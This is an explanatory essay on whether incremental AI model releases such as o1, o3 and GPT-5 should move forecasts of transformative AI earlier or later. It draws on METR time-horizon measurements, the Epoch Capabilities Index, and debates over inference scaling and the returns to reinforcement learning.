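# Whether an incremental AI model release should lengthen or shorten forecasts of transformative AI

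## What forecasters are predicting and how a release is measured

Forecasters revise their estimates of when very powerful AI will arrive as new evidence appears, and much of that evidence comes from new models released by a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most of these releases are incremental, meaning that the new model improves on the last one by about as much as recent progress would have suggested. Even people who agree on such a model's abilities disagree about whether it should move the forecast date earlier or later.

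GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, divided people in this way. The writer of the technology newsletter Exponential View called it "evolutionary rather than revolutionary" in the Financial Times, according to an essay reposted by the blog cobazpost. In tdo's thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025), on the forum LessWrong, one commenter took the model's score on a closely watched test as strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress published that spring by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. Other people see steady exponential growth as a reason to forecast early dates, since anything that keeps doubling soon gets large. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a post from early 2026, used the current rate of improvement to give a median estimate of about three years until artificial general intelligence, even with a likely slowdown.

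### A timeline is a spread of dates

A timeline is a forecast of when a stated AI milestone will arrive. It should give probabilities over a range of dates, but people usually quote only the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead of the AI Futures Project gave three such forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* for one milestone, which they call the Automated Coder (AC). All three forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

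| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasts are within five months of each other at the early end, about two years apart at the median, and forty years apart at the 90% date. So they disagree mostly about how long things could take if progress is slow, and the medians show little of this. A new model might shorten the long tail of Lifland's forecast while barely changing his median, and anyone following only the median would conclude that he had learned nothing from the release.

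### The milestones

Transformative AI means AI powerful enough to change the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Because it is defined by its effects, when it arrives depends on how quickly firms, governments and factories respond as well as on what the models can do.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, though forecasters differ on what that requires. Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI", which it defines partly by intellectual ability at or above that of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. A system could do nearly everything an average office worker does and still fall well short of that standard. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government to expect powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* treats this prediction as an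 AGI timeline and doubts it.

Other milestones concern the work of building AI. An Automated Coder exists when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can take over AI research itself, including choosing what to try next. AI research is fully automated when a laboratory in practice runs it without people. A company could have an SAR without full automation if it kept human researchers in charge, either out of caution or because a regulator required it.

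The forecast date depends on which of these milestones is used, even when the forecasters and the evidence are the same. In November 2026 the AI Futures forecasters revised their views again, as quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi. All of them now thought that an SAR would likely arrive during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that what they call Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which could automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028.

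Even that gap is narrow, because these forecasters expect an SAR to build better AI systems quickly. Someone who expects AI research to run into other bottlenecks, or offices to be harder to automate than laboratories, will put years between the two milestones. A commenter under *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) gave a median of early 2031 for full automation of AI research, then moved to slightly later dates overall after more careful thought, ending up near Lifland but with an earlier date for AC and a later one for TED-AI. The commenter admitted that these views were not very stable on reflection. No new model had prompted the change, and some of the movement that people attribute to a launch probably also comes from further reflection.

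### What a new model name covers

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes later. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin explains that in the form that matters most here, the model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to success. A reasoning model has learned in this way to work through a problem at length before answering. It can often do better still if the user pays for more computation on each question, which is called inference scaling.

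A version number need not correspond to any of this. The company picks the name, and it can train an existing pretrained model further with reinforcement learning and sell the result under a new number. A whole-number step may therefore involve less new training than a step of 0.1, so counting product names is a poor way to count training runs. Forecasters need to measure the models themselves, and two measures have become standard.

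### METR's time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. It uses more than a hundred automatically scored tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it has no reliable human times, so it uses expert estimates or its quality testers' times.

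The model then attempts every task several times (six, in METR's current practice), with software that lets it use tools. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. METR next fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write it is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time the task takes a person, k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve stands at 80%.

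For GPT-5, tdo reported horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points fix the curve, with k at about 0.8, and imply success on roughly two-thirds of one-hour tasks and about a quarter of eight-hour ones. Results varied widely even among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Wiblin points out that repeated attempts help only with the mixed group, so a company could not hand over a whole category of work at the 50% horizon just by letting the model retry.

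The time horizon does not measure how long a model works by itself. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The measure's main weakness is that it is less reliable for the most capable models. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. It estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, noted that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." With so few tasks that are hard enough, the estimates also depend more on analysis choices. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical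 mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Above 16 hours, the chart can show that a model is very capable, but not much about how far it is ahead of another.

That notice applies to METR's Time Horizon 1.1 task suite. METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) on 20 November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, describes much longer and more open-ended tasks in the update. The models did badly on some of the open-ended tasks. In one, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

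What the tasks represent is also disputed. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that they are contrived and that the human testers are a small and biased sample. METR partly agrees, acknowledging that its tasks are cleaner than most real work and that its testers come to each one fresh, so they resemble a new hire or a freelancer more than an employee who knows the code. These differences appear to have a large effect on the results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, up from 23% in March. That would put the 50% horizon on this work at a few hours at most, many months after METR's tests had produced figures above ten hours. The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI estimated both the task lengths and the successes. Naam, in *The Most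 Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses similar data to argue that forecasts built on METR's chart overstate both present ability and its growth. This objection is a strong reason not to treat 12 hours on METR's scale as 12 hours of anybody's job, but it matters less when the scale is used to compare one model with the next, which is mostly what assessing a release requires.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

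Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Wiblin says it uses 40 benchmarks. A plain average would not work because developers do not run every model on every benchmark, old benchmarks become so easy that all new models score near 100%, and scores on hard new ones start near zero.

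Epoch's solution comes from the statistics used to compare pupils who sit school exams of different difficulty. The method assigns each model a number for ability, and each benchmark one number for difficulty and another for how sharply scores rise with ability. A model's expected score on a benchmark is an S-shaped function of ability minus difficulty. Epoch fits these numbers to all the known scores at once. Scoring 70% on a hard benchmark therefore implies more ability than scoring 70% on an easy one, and Epoch can compare two models with no benchmark in common as long as other models' scores connect the benchmarks they took. Anthropic computes its own version, the AECI, which also covers models it has not released.

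The index handles saturation better than a single test does, since Epoch can keep adding harder benchmarks. Its main limit is that it combines uneven abilities into one number whose unit has no meaning outside the index, so nobody can say what five more points would allow a model to do in an office. The results also depend on the mix of benchmarks. When Epoch looked for a recent speed-up in AI progress, the three metrics that showed one leaned towards programming and mathematics, where companies had concentrated their reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

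Neither measure converts directly into a milestone. Lifland and colleagues used time horizons to predict when the Automated Coder would arrive, but they concede that it is unclear what time horizon would correspond to that milestone, or whether any finite one would. By August 2026 they had added two more methods, one extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers and the other extrapolating AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, and they found this agreement somewhat encouraging.

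### Comparing a release with what people expected

A release is evidence about timelines only to the extent that it differs from what the forecaster expected. This largely explains the split over GPT-5. Forecasters who had counted on a leap had reason to move their dates later, while those who had feared an imminent stall had reason to move them earlier. Those who had confidently expected the trend to continue had little reason to change their dates. "Expected" here has to cover the full range of outcomes a forecaster thought possible, because a result in the middle of that range is still evidence against the extremes.

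Whether a release beats expectations also depends on which trend the forecaster extrapolates. On Wiblin's reading, METR's 50% horizon doubled about every seven months until mid-2024 and has doubled about every four months since. Over a year, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by 3.3 and the faster one by 8. A model with five times the horizon of its predecessor from a year earlier would be ahead of the slower trend and behind the faster one, so two people could agree on the measurement but disagree about whether it was above or below expectations.

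A release is easiest to compare with expectations when someone has written down a forecast beforehand. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Steady growth from there to her median would have implied seven hours or less for a model released in February. Opus 4.6 came out that month and was measured at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecast already looked much too conservative, though she did not take the exact figure literally. The uncertainty interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, well beyond seven hours at the upper end but also including it, so the measurement alone could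 not show how large her error was.

Mowshowitz is more critical of revisions. After METR reported in November 2026 on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, he wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone making a major update had probably been wrong before. This is too strong as a general rule, since a forecaster who sensibly gave a result a one-in-ten chance should revise substantially when it happens. Repeated revisions in the same direction are more worrying, because by the third or fourth the forecaster could have anticipated the next one. The word "again" in Cotra's title suggests that her revisions may fit this pattern.

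## o1 and o3: reasoning models that brought forecasts forward

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, and the full o1 in December. Later that month it announced test results for the next model, o3, which it released in April 2025. Earlier GPT models mostly answered straight away, whereas o1 first writes a long chain of thought, in which it can split a problem into steps, correct a mistake and try another approach.

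OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1's accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each question. This mattered more for forecasters than any single score. Until then, companies had improved their models largely by making pretraining bigger. OpenAI had now found two more ways to improve them with added computation, both starting from almost none.

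On the 2024 AIME, a hard maths exam for American school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%. In simulated programming contests, GPT-4o ranked in the 11th percentile of human competitors and o1 in the 89th. OpenAI also had people compare anonymised answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o to open-ended requests. They strongly preferred o1-preview for maths, coding and data analysis, but not for some language tasks.

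The o3 results in December looked more like a break with the past. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles that tests whether a model can solve unfamiliar problems. OpenAI's models had taken four years to get from 0% to 5% on it. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. It wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3."

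The same report gives several reasons for caution. OpenAI had trained this o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles. By ARC Prize's later price estimates, the two runs cost about $26 and $4,560 per puzzle, compared with roughly $5 to pay a person. o3 still failed some very easy puzzles, and ARC Prize did not consider it AGI. The o3 that OpenAI released in April was also a different version from the one ARC Prize had tested.

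### The size of the jump

METR's time horizon for o1-preview was slightly below trend. *AI Doubling Rate*, a course page that reproduces METR's original figures, lists 50% horizons of 9 minutes for GPT-4o, 19 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 22 minutes for o1-preview. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, came out in June 2024. At the seven-month doubling time of that period, the horizon would have grown from 19 minutes to about 25 by September, when o1-preview came out.

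The released o3 had a horizon of about an hour and a half, well above the 50 minutes or so that the old pace would have given by April 2025. Measured from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the horizon had doubled roughly every four and a half months.

These values are approximate. METR slightly modified the software around o1-preview, according to *METR Time Horizons*, and later replaced part of its task suite. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on the newer suite, the new estimates generally fell within the original confidence intervals.

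The Epoch Capabilities Index shows a change of pace at about the same time. Wiblin reads it as rising at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024, and two to three times faster from September 2024 onwards, though he adds that other analyses of the data show a smaller acceleration. A change of pace only becomes visible after several more models have come out, so people who revised their forecasts in January 2025 had mainly exam scores and a demonstration as evidence.

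### Who moved to earlier dates

*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) describes what the heads of three leading companies were saying in early 2025. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that January, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, usually more cautious, thought AGI was probably three to five years away. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought a "country of geniuses" in a data centre was quite likely within two to three years.

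These statements are weak evidence of how much anyone's forecast had changed. Wiblin gives no earlier forecast by any of the three speakers for comparison, and Altman's statement contains no date. All three speakers also had a commercial interest in sounding confident.

The public also expected faster progress than the more bullish forecasters did. *AI 2027* describes the full automation of AI research in 2027, and its large audience helped spread the expectation of very fast progress. But its writers thought a superhuman coder would arrive about a year and a half later than in their story. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the forecast date for AGI was July 2031 at the start of 2025, and it moved more than two years later over the following year.

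Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research set out a more explicit case for very fast progress in 2025, which he had found reasonably compelling around the time of the o3 announcement. The case was that companies were still using little computation for reinforcement learning and could increase it quickly. OpenAI also might not yet have tried hard to train its models on long software engineering tasks, which would leave easy gains. Larger pretraining runs might have disappointed for accidental reasons that developers would fix. By July 2025 he was more doubtful, partly because Anthropic's new models had fallen somewhat short of what this case implied.

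He argued that scaling reinforcement learning quickly would bring fast progress only if companies could train models directly on useful work, or if training on something as artificial as competition programming also made them better at useful work. The most excited forecasters relied on the second possibility.

### The bet on transfer

This kind of reinforcement learning needs answers that a computer can check, and a computer cannot easily check whether a model has organised a good conference. But if practice on maths and code made a model better at reasoning in general, the skill would carry over to such tasks without anyone needing to check them. Progress on messy work could then have been very quick, because it would have taken companies little extra work beyond training they already knew how to do.

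Developers had earlier trained language models to follow instructions and be helpful, and this worked for nearly everything users asked for, including kinds of request the training had not covered. Wiblin thinks this primed people to expect the same from training in reasoning.

The precedent was arguably a poor guide, because training a model to follow instructions mostly teaches it to use knowledge it already has from pretraining. Organising an event, by contrast, means keeping a plan going for weeks while suppliers fail to reply and guests change their minds, and text from the internet contains few complete records of anyone doing that. An early hint also came from OpenAI's comparison of o1-preview with GPT-4o, in which people strongly preferred the new model in the areas closest to its training but did not prefer it in some others.

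The expected transfer mostly failed to appear during 2025. The reasoning models were much better at maths, logic and code, but they could not reliably book a flight. A senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that this had moved him towards later dates for AGI. Transfer had been one plausible route to unexpectedly rapid progress, and he now regarded it as basically ruled out.

The employee's reasoning for moving to later dates is sound, even though models improved so much that year. Anyone who would have moved to earlier dates on seeing transfer succeed has to move at least a little later on seeing it fail. How far depends on how likely transfer seemed beforehand, which Wiblin does not report. The failure of transfer also does not rule out the direct approach. Claude Opus 4.5 made AI agents much more useful at the end of the year, and Wiblin attributes this to Anthropic training its models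 specifically for such work.

### What the extra thinking cost

Forecasters also began to worry that companies could not repeat the gains they had just made. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, made the most detailed case for this concern. A reasoning model can beat its predecessor because training improved its reasoning, or because it spends longer on each question. A company pays for training once, but pays for the extra time whenever somebody uses the model.

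In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord tried to separate the gains due to better reasoning from those due to longer output, using Epoch AI's data on two Anthropic models. The reasoning model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which he assumed Anthropic had trained from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each of three benchmarks, he plotted the reasoning model's score against its output length, fitted a line, and read off the score at the older model's output length. He attributed any improvement over the older model at that length to better reasoning, and the rest of the gain to longer output.

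| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer output | Share from longer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (maths) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The comparison covers only one pair of models from one company. Ord also acknowledges that a straight line fits poorly near 0%, which exaggerates the share on the mock AIME. The split describes costs more than causes, because reinforcement learning taught the model to make good use of up to 30 times as much output. The costs still matter for a forecast. Drawing on Ord's work, Wiblin concluded in January 2026 that more than two-thirds of the improvement had come from longer thinking. He argued that companies had been able to go from almost no thinking time to about a minute, but that the world did not have enough chips to go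 on to ten or a hundred minutes for ordinary use.

Using more computation for training instead looked no better. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compared the slopes of the two charts OpenAI published with o1. Increasing the computation per answer a hundredfold raised the model's AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would need 10,000 times as much training.

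While reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the budget, companies could afford such increases. If it costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total training bill by only about 9%. Once a company spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a chart in July 2025 suggesting that it had reached this point with its model Grok 4. Ord thought that one or two more jumps were possible before the cheap gains ran out. The forum version of the piece, *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025), concludes that the finding "lengthens timelines".

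Ord then looked for the same problem in METR's results in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* He divided the cost of running a model on a task at the limit of its time horizon by the hours the task takes a person. o3 cost $350 per hour of human work, compared with $120 for a human engineer. If the best models reached longer horizons only by spending more per hour, METR's trend would overstate the length of task a business could afford to give them. Ord warned that the prices for OpenAI's models seemed to be estimates and could be several times too high. If they were three times too high, o3 would cost about as much per hour as the human engineer.

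### Replies to Ord

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reasoning models get much of their benefit from longer output, but disputes how long the extra cost lasts. The price of reaching a given level of ability falls by very roughly five to ten times a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, and the cost of reaching that score had fallen by about two-thirds. At Epoch's rates, a task that a model can first do at ten times the human price would fall to the human price within 12 to 17 months. That would delay the economic effects of a new model by a year or so.

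Epoch also thinks the evidence on reinforcement learning is thin. Ord read his slopes from only a few points, and better training algorithms can make the slope much steeper. Epoch's complaint that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axis is less convincing, because OpenAI later published a version with relative values that matched Ord's reading.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects to how people were using the term inference scaling. A model writes more on an eight-hour task than on a ten-minute one, as a person would. The post therefore proposes measuring the cost of AI as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same task. If that fraction rises as tasks get longer, the gains must slow once AI costs as much as people do. Progress that keeps the fraction constant is sustainable because it doesn't face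 this limit. The post's charts use invented data for illustration, and Redwood says only that it suspects most progress in 2025 was sustainable.

Redwood later applied the idea to METR's tasks. According to Wiblin, it found that AI's cost per successfully completed task had stayed at around 3% of the human cost even as the tasks grew. Because of this finding, he withdrew much of his earlier claim in July 2026. He no longer expected inference costs to hold back AI much over the next few years, though he noted that this was one analysis of one benchmark.

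Redwood's figure of 3% of the human cost is compatible with Ord's $350 an hour, which is nearly three times the human rate, because the two figures measure different things. Ord priced tasks at the edge of a model's ability, where large amounts of extra computation bring little improvement, while Redwood's figure describes successful runs. Ord also calculated the lowest hourly rate that each model achieved at any task length, and these ranged from $0.40 to $40. Three per cent of the $120 human rate is $3.60, well within that range. Counting failed attempts would raise Redwood's figure, but only to 6% if half the runs failed at the same average cost.

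Redwood's result is also compatible with Ord's comparison of the two Claude models. Both models answered the same questions, which would take a person the same time, so a thirtyfold increase in output was a large rise in cost relative to a human. The first step to reasoning models seems to have relied heavily on longer thinking, but Redwood's result undermines the prediction that later progress would depend on the same kind of increase.

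### How far the launch should have moved a forecast

An example with invented numbers shows how much depended on transfer. Suppose that before o1, a forecaster puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at 60% if someone finds a training method that carries over to messy work, and at 20% otherwise. She thinks there is a 10% chance that someone will find such a method, so her forecast is 24%. Then o3 appears, and she decides there is a 50% chance that reinforcement learning is the method. Her forecast rises to 40%, although nobody has yet tested whether it transfers. When transfer fails, her forecast drops to 20%, below her original 24%. Wiblin describes a similar pattern, in which forecasts at the end of 2025 put AGI later than they had before reasoning models.

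She would be wrong to fall back all the way, though, because reinforcement learning had worked very well on checkable problems, and companies could try to make more kinds of work checkable. That should raise her 20% to perhaps 30%, somewhat above her original 24%. She would need some other reason to expect slower progress before going below 24%. Ord gave two in 2025, the cost of longer answers and the poor returns to reinforcement learning. The evidence for the first now looks much weaker, and the second still rests on a few points read from OpenAI's charts.

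## GPT-5: an on-trend release that pushed forecasts back

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. It improved on earlier models about as much as recent progress had suggested. That month, some forecasters still pushed back their published timelines, and several newspapers and magazines asked whether AI progress was stalling. People had been imagining GPT-5 for more than two years, and many had imagined something more dramatic.

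### What people expected from the name

Each of OpenAI's earlier whole-number models had been a big step. In *GPT-5: a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford recalls that GPT-2 (2019) was the first language model to write coherent paragraphs. GPT-3 could do some useful work after seeing a few examples, and GPT-4 could pass a bar exam and help programmers. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI had also trained each model with about 100 times as much computation as the one before.

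After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, people used "GPT-5" as a stand-in for the next generation of AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Many expected GPT-5 in 2024, according to *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025). OpenAI instead released models under other names, including GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 and o3. Wildeford repeats a rumour that the company had considered calling three of them GPT-5.

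In February 2025 Altman said that GPT-5 would arrive within months. In a LessWrong discussion about what people could learn from it, one writer thought that progress had slowed since the early GPT models. Another person replied that the gaps between releases had always been growing. OpenAI had taken 248 days to go from GPT-1 to GPT-2, another 469 to reach GPT-3 and another 1,020 to reach GPT-4. By that pattern, GPT-5 was not due until September 2028. The first writer partly conceded and proposed a test. If GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 as much as earlier whole-number versions had improved on their predecessors, progress had not slowed much. The writer would also watch whether the model started "doing anything important".

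Setting a test in advance was useful, but this one only worked if the version number still marked the same kind of step. Altman had already suggested that it would not when he described GPT-5 as a system combining much of OpenAI's technology, including o3. Another person in the thread pointed out that this product was completely different from a model trained with 100 times GPT-4's computation.

OpenAI did little to lower expectations. According to Gary Marcus's *GPT-5: Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming*, Altman posted a still from a Star Wars film before the launch, and the post got almost six million views. At the launch, Altman compared using GPT-5 to talking to a PhD-level expert on any topic.

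### The measurements

The table gives METR's 50% time horizons, as first published and as re-estimated in January 2026 on METR's newer set of tasks, and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Released | Horizon, original tasks | Horizon, newer tasks | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 125.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 34 minutes | 2 hours 1 minute | 146.8 |
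| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 3 hours 34 minutes | 150.0 |

Wildeford had forecast a horizon of 2.9 hours for GPT-5, with a 90% interval from 1.4 to 4.4 hours. METR's first estimate was a little below his forecast and well inside the interval.

GPT-5 also did well on the LessWrong writer's test. Epoch AI calculated that GPT-5's horizon was 25 times GPT-4's and that GPT-4's was 36 times GPT-3's, and found both gains consistent with the long-run trend. The gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was smaller, but it took 29 months rather than 34. The horizon therefore doubled at much the same pace in both periods, every 6.6 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and every 6.2 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

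The gain over o3 was much smaller. GPT-5's horizon was about one and a half times o3's on the original tasks, and its ECI score was 3.2 points higher. By April 2025, o3 had already made about seven-eighths of the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5, both on the ECI and on METR's scale measured in doublings, so anyone who had used o3 had already seen most of what GPT-5 added to GPT-4. Epoch AI puts GPT-5 only 1.3 points above o3-pro, an expensive version of o3 released in June, and that difference is well within the uncertainty.

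Whether progress slowed after o3 depends on which of METR's estimates one uses. On the original tasks, the increase from o3 to GPT-5 implies a doubling time of about seven months, the same as the older, slower trend. The newer tasks imply four and a half months, because METR's re-estimate raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and o3's by only 29%. The statistical correction of March 2026 may have removed some of that difference, and the two models' intervals overlap on both sets of tasks. Forecasters in August 2025 had only the original figures, which made recent progress look slower than the later estimates did.

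Other tests gave mixed results. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, GPT-4 Turbo (late 2023) solved 2.8% and GPT-5 solved 65%, according to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*. OpenAI reported 74.9% from its own testing. But GPT-5 scored below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, released two days earlier, in Epoch AI's tests, and below xAI's Grok 4 on the ARC-AGI puzzles. The Center for AI Safety described GPT-5 as a consolidation of what OpenAI had developed since GPT-4.

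### A smaller training run than GPT-4.5's

Epoch AI thinks OpenAI very likely used less computation to train GPT-5 than it did to train GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025. No earlier GPT model had used less than its predecessor. The comparison covers only the final training run. If one includes experiments, OpenAI probably used more computation to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, since its projected spending on research computation rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

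Epoch explains the choice with rough, illustrative costs. Suppose OpenAI spent $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on later training. New techniques for reasoning models made later training so much more effective that OpenAI could get the same overall performance with $2 million of it and only $20 million of pretraining. OpenAI could then get a better model by improving the later training than by paying for another giant pretraining run.

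OpenAI might have done even better by applying the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself. But that would have required many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and probably more good training problems than it had. OpenAI was also in a hurry because Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding.

GPT-5 therefore did not test whether a much bigger pretraining run would produce a much better model. GPT-4.5 came closer, since OpenAI had pretrained it with about ten times as much computation as GPT-4. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow used eight of Meta's Llama 3 models to estimate how scores rise with pretraining, and found that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as the estimate predicted. GPT-4.5 also scored 11 points above GPT-4 on the ECI, but training in reasoning had helped more, since o1, released two months before GPT-4.5, scored five points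 higher still.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought this kind of explanation missed the point, because people kept saying that GPT-5 was not a much larger model without asking why OpenAI had not made one. The commenter said the company had tried for two years, at enormous cost, and failed. Epoch itself thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch analyst Josh You said he believed OpenAI saw it as a disaster that its big model was worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic.

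OpenAI's choice is some evidence that pretraining had become a worse investment than the alternative. It is weaker evidence that pretraining had stopped working, because a company with too few chips will put off its second-best option even if it is still good. Altman blamed a shortage of chips, and said that OpenAI could have made another giant model but would have had to disappoint many of the people who wanted to use it.

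Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more computation than GPT-4.5. By one estimate, companies could increase the computation for the later stage of training tenfold every four months. At that rate, the cheap increases that Ord described would soon run out, and further increases would need bigger training runs overall.

### The case for a plateau

Marcus had argued for years that making language models bigger would not lead to AGI, and he took GPT-5 as confirmation. On launch day he wrote in *GPT-5 hot take* that "AGI 2027" seemed more remote by the day. He told the Financial Times that GPT-5 had been the central icon of the scaling approach to AGI, and that it had not worked.

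Michael Rovatsos, an AI researcher, made a more cautious argument in the University of Edinburgh's *GPT-5: has AI just plateaued?* GPT-5 could not learn from its own experience, and it got a map of North America badly wrong. In his view, its main technical novelty was a router, which sends each question either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons at length. Other companies already made money by adding such components to language models to make them more dependable. He suggested that if OpenAI now relied on the same approach, it might be admitting that the models themselves could not get much better.

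Together with the history of GPT-4.5, these points make a serious case that progress was slowing. Until 2023, OpenAI improved its models by training each one with about 100 times as much computation as the last. It then built a much larger model, found it disappointing, and gave the name GPT-5 to a cheaper system that was only modestly better than o3. On this view, pretraining no longer produced big improvements. Training in reasoning had produced further improvements, but o1 and o3 had already used up the easy gains, and nothing was ready to replace either method.

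Some of the press coverage relied on a weaker argument. New Scientist found that, on many benchmarks, GPT-5 improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. When Obsolete asked which benchmarks, the reporter named two. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 86%, and GPT-5 added only a few points. On HumanEval, a coding test, the three models scored 0%, 67% and 93%. GPT-4's scores left room to gain at most 14 points on MMLU and 33 on HumanEval, so neither test could have shown a second gain as large as the first.

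### Why others thought the launch had misled people

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, agreed that OpenAI had botched the launch and overhyped the model, but thought critics had mistaken this for a lack of progress. OpenAI made GPT-5 the only model in ChatGPT without warning. The router failed immediately, and the company had to give paying users their old models back (*GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*). Ethan Mollick, quoted in Willison (2025), complained that people who asked "GPT-5" a question sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst. In one widely used ranking, GPT-5 came first at its highest reasoning setting but below the older GPT-4.1 at its lowest.

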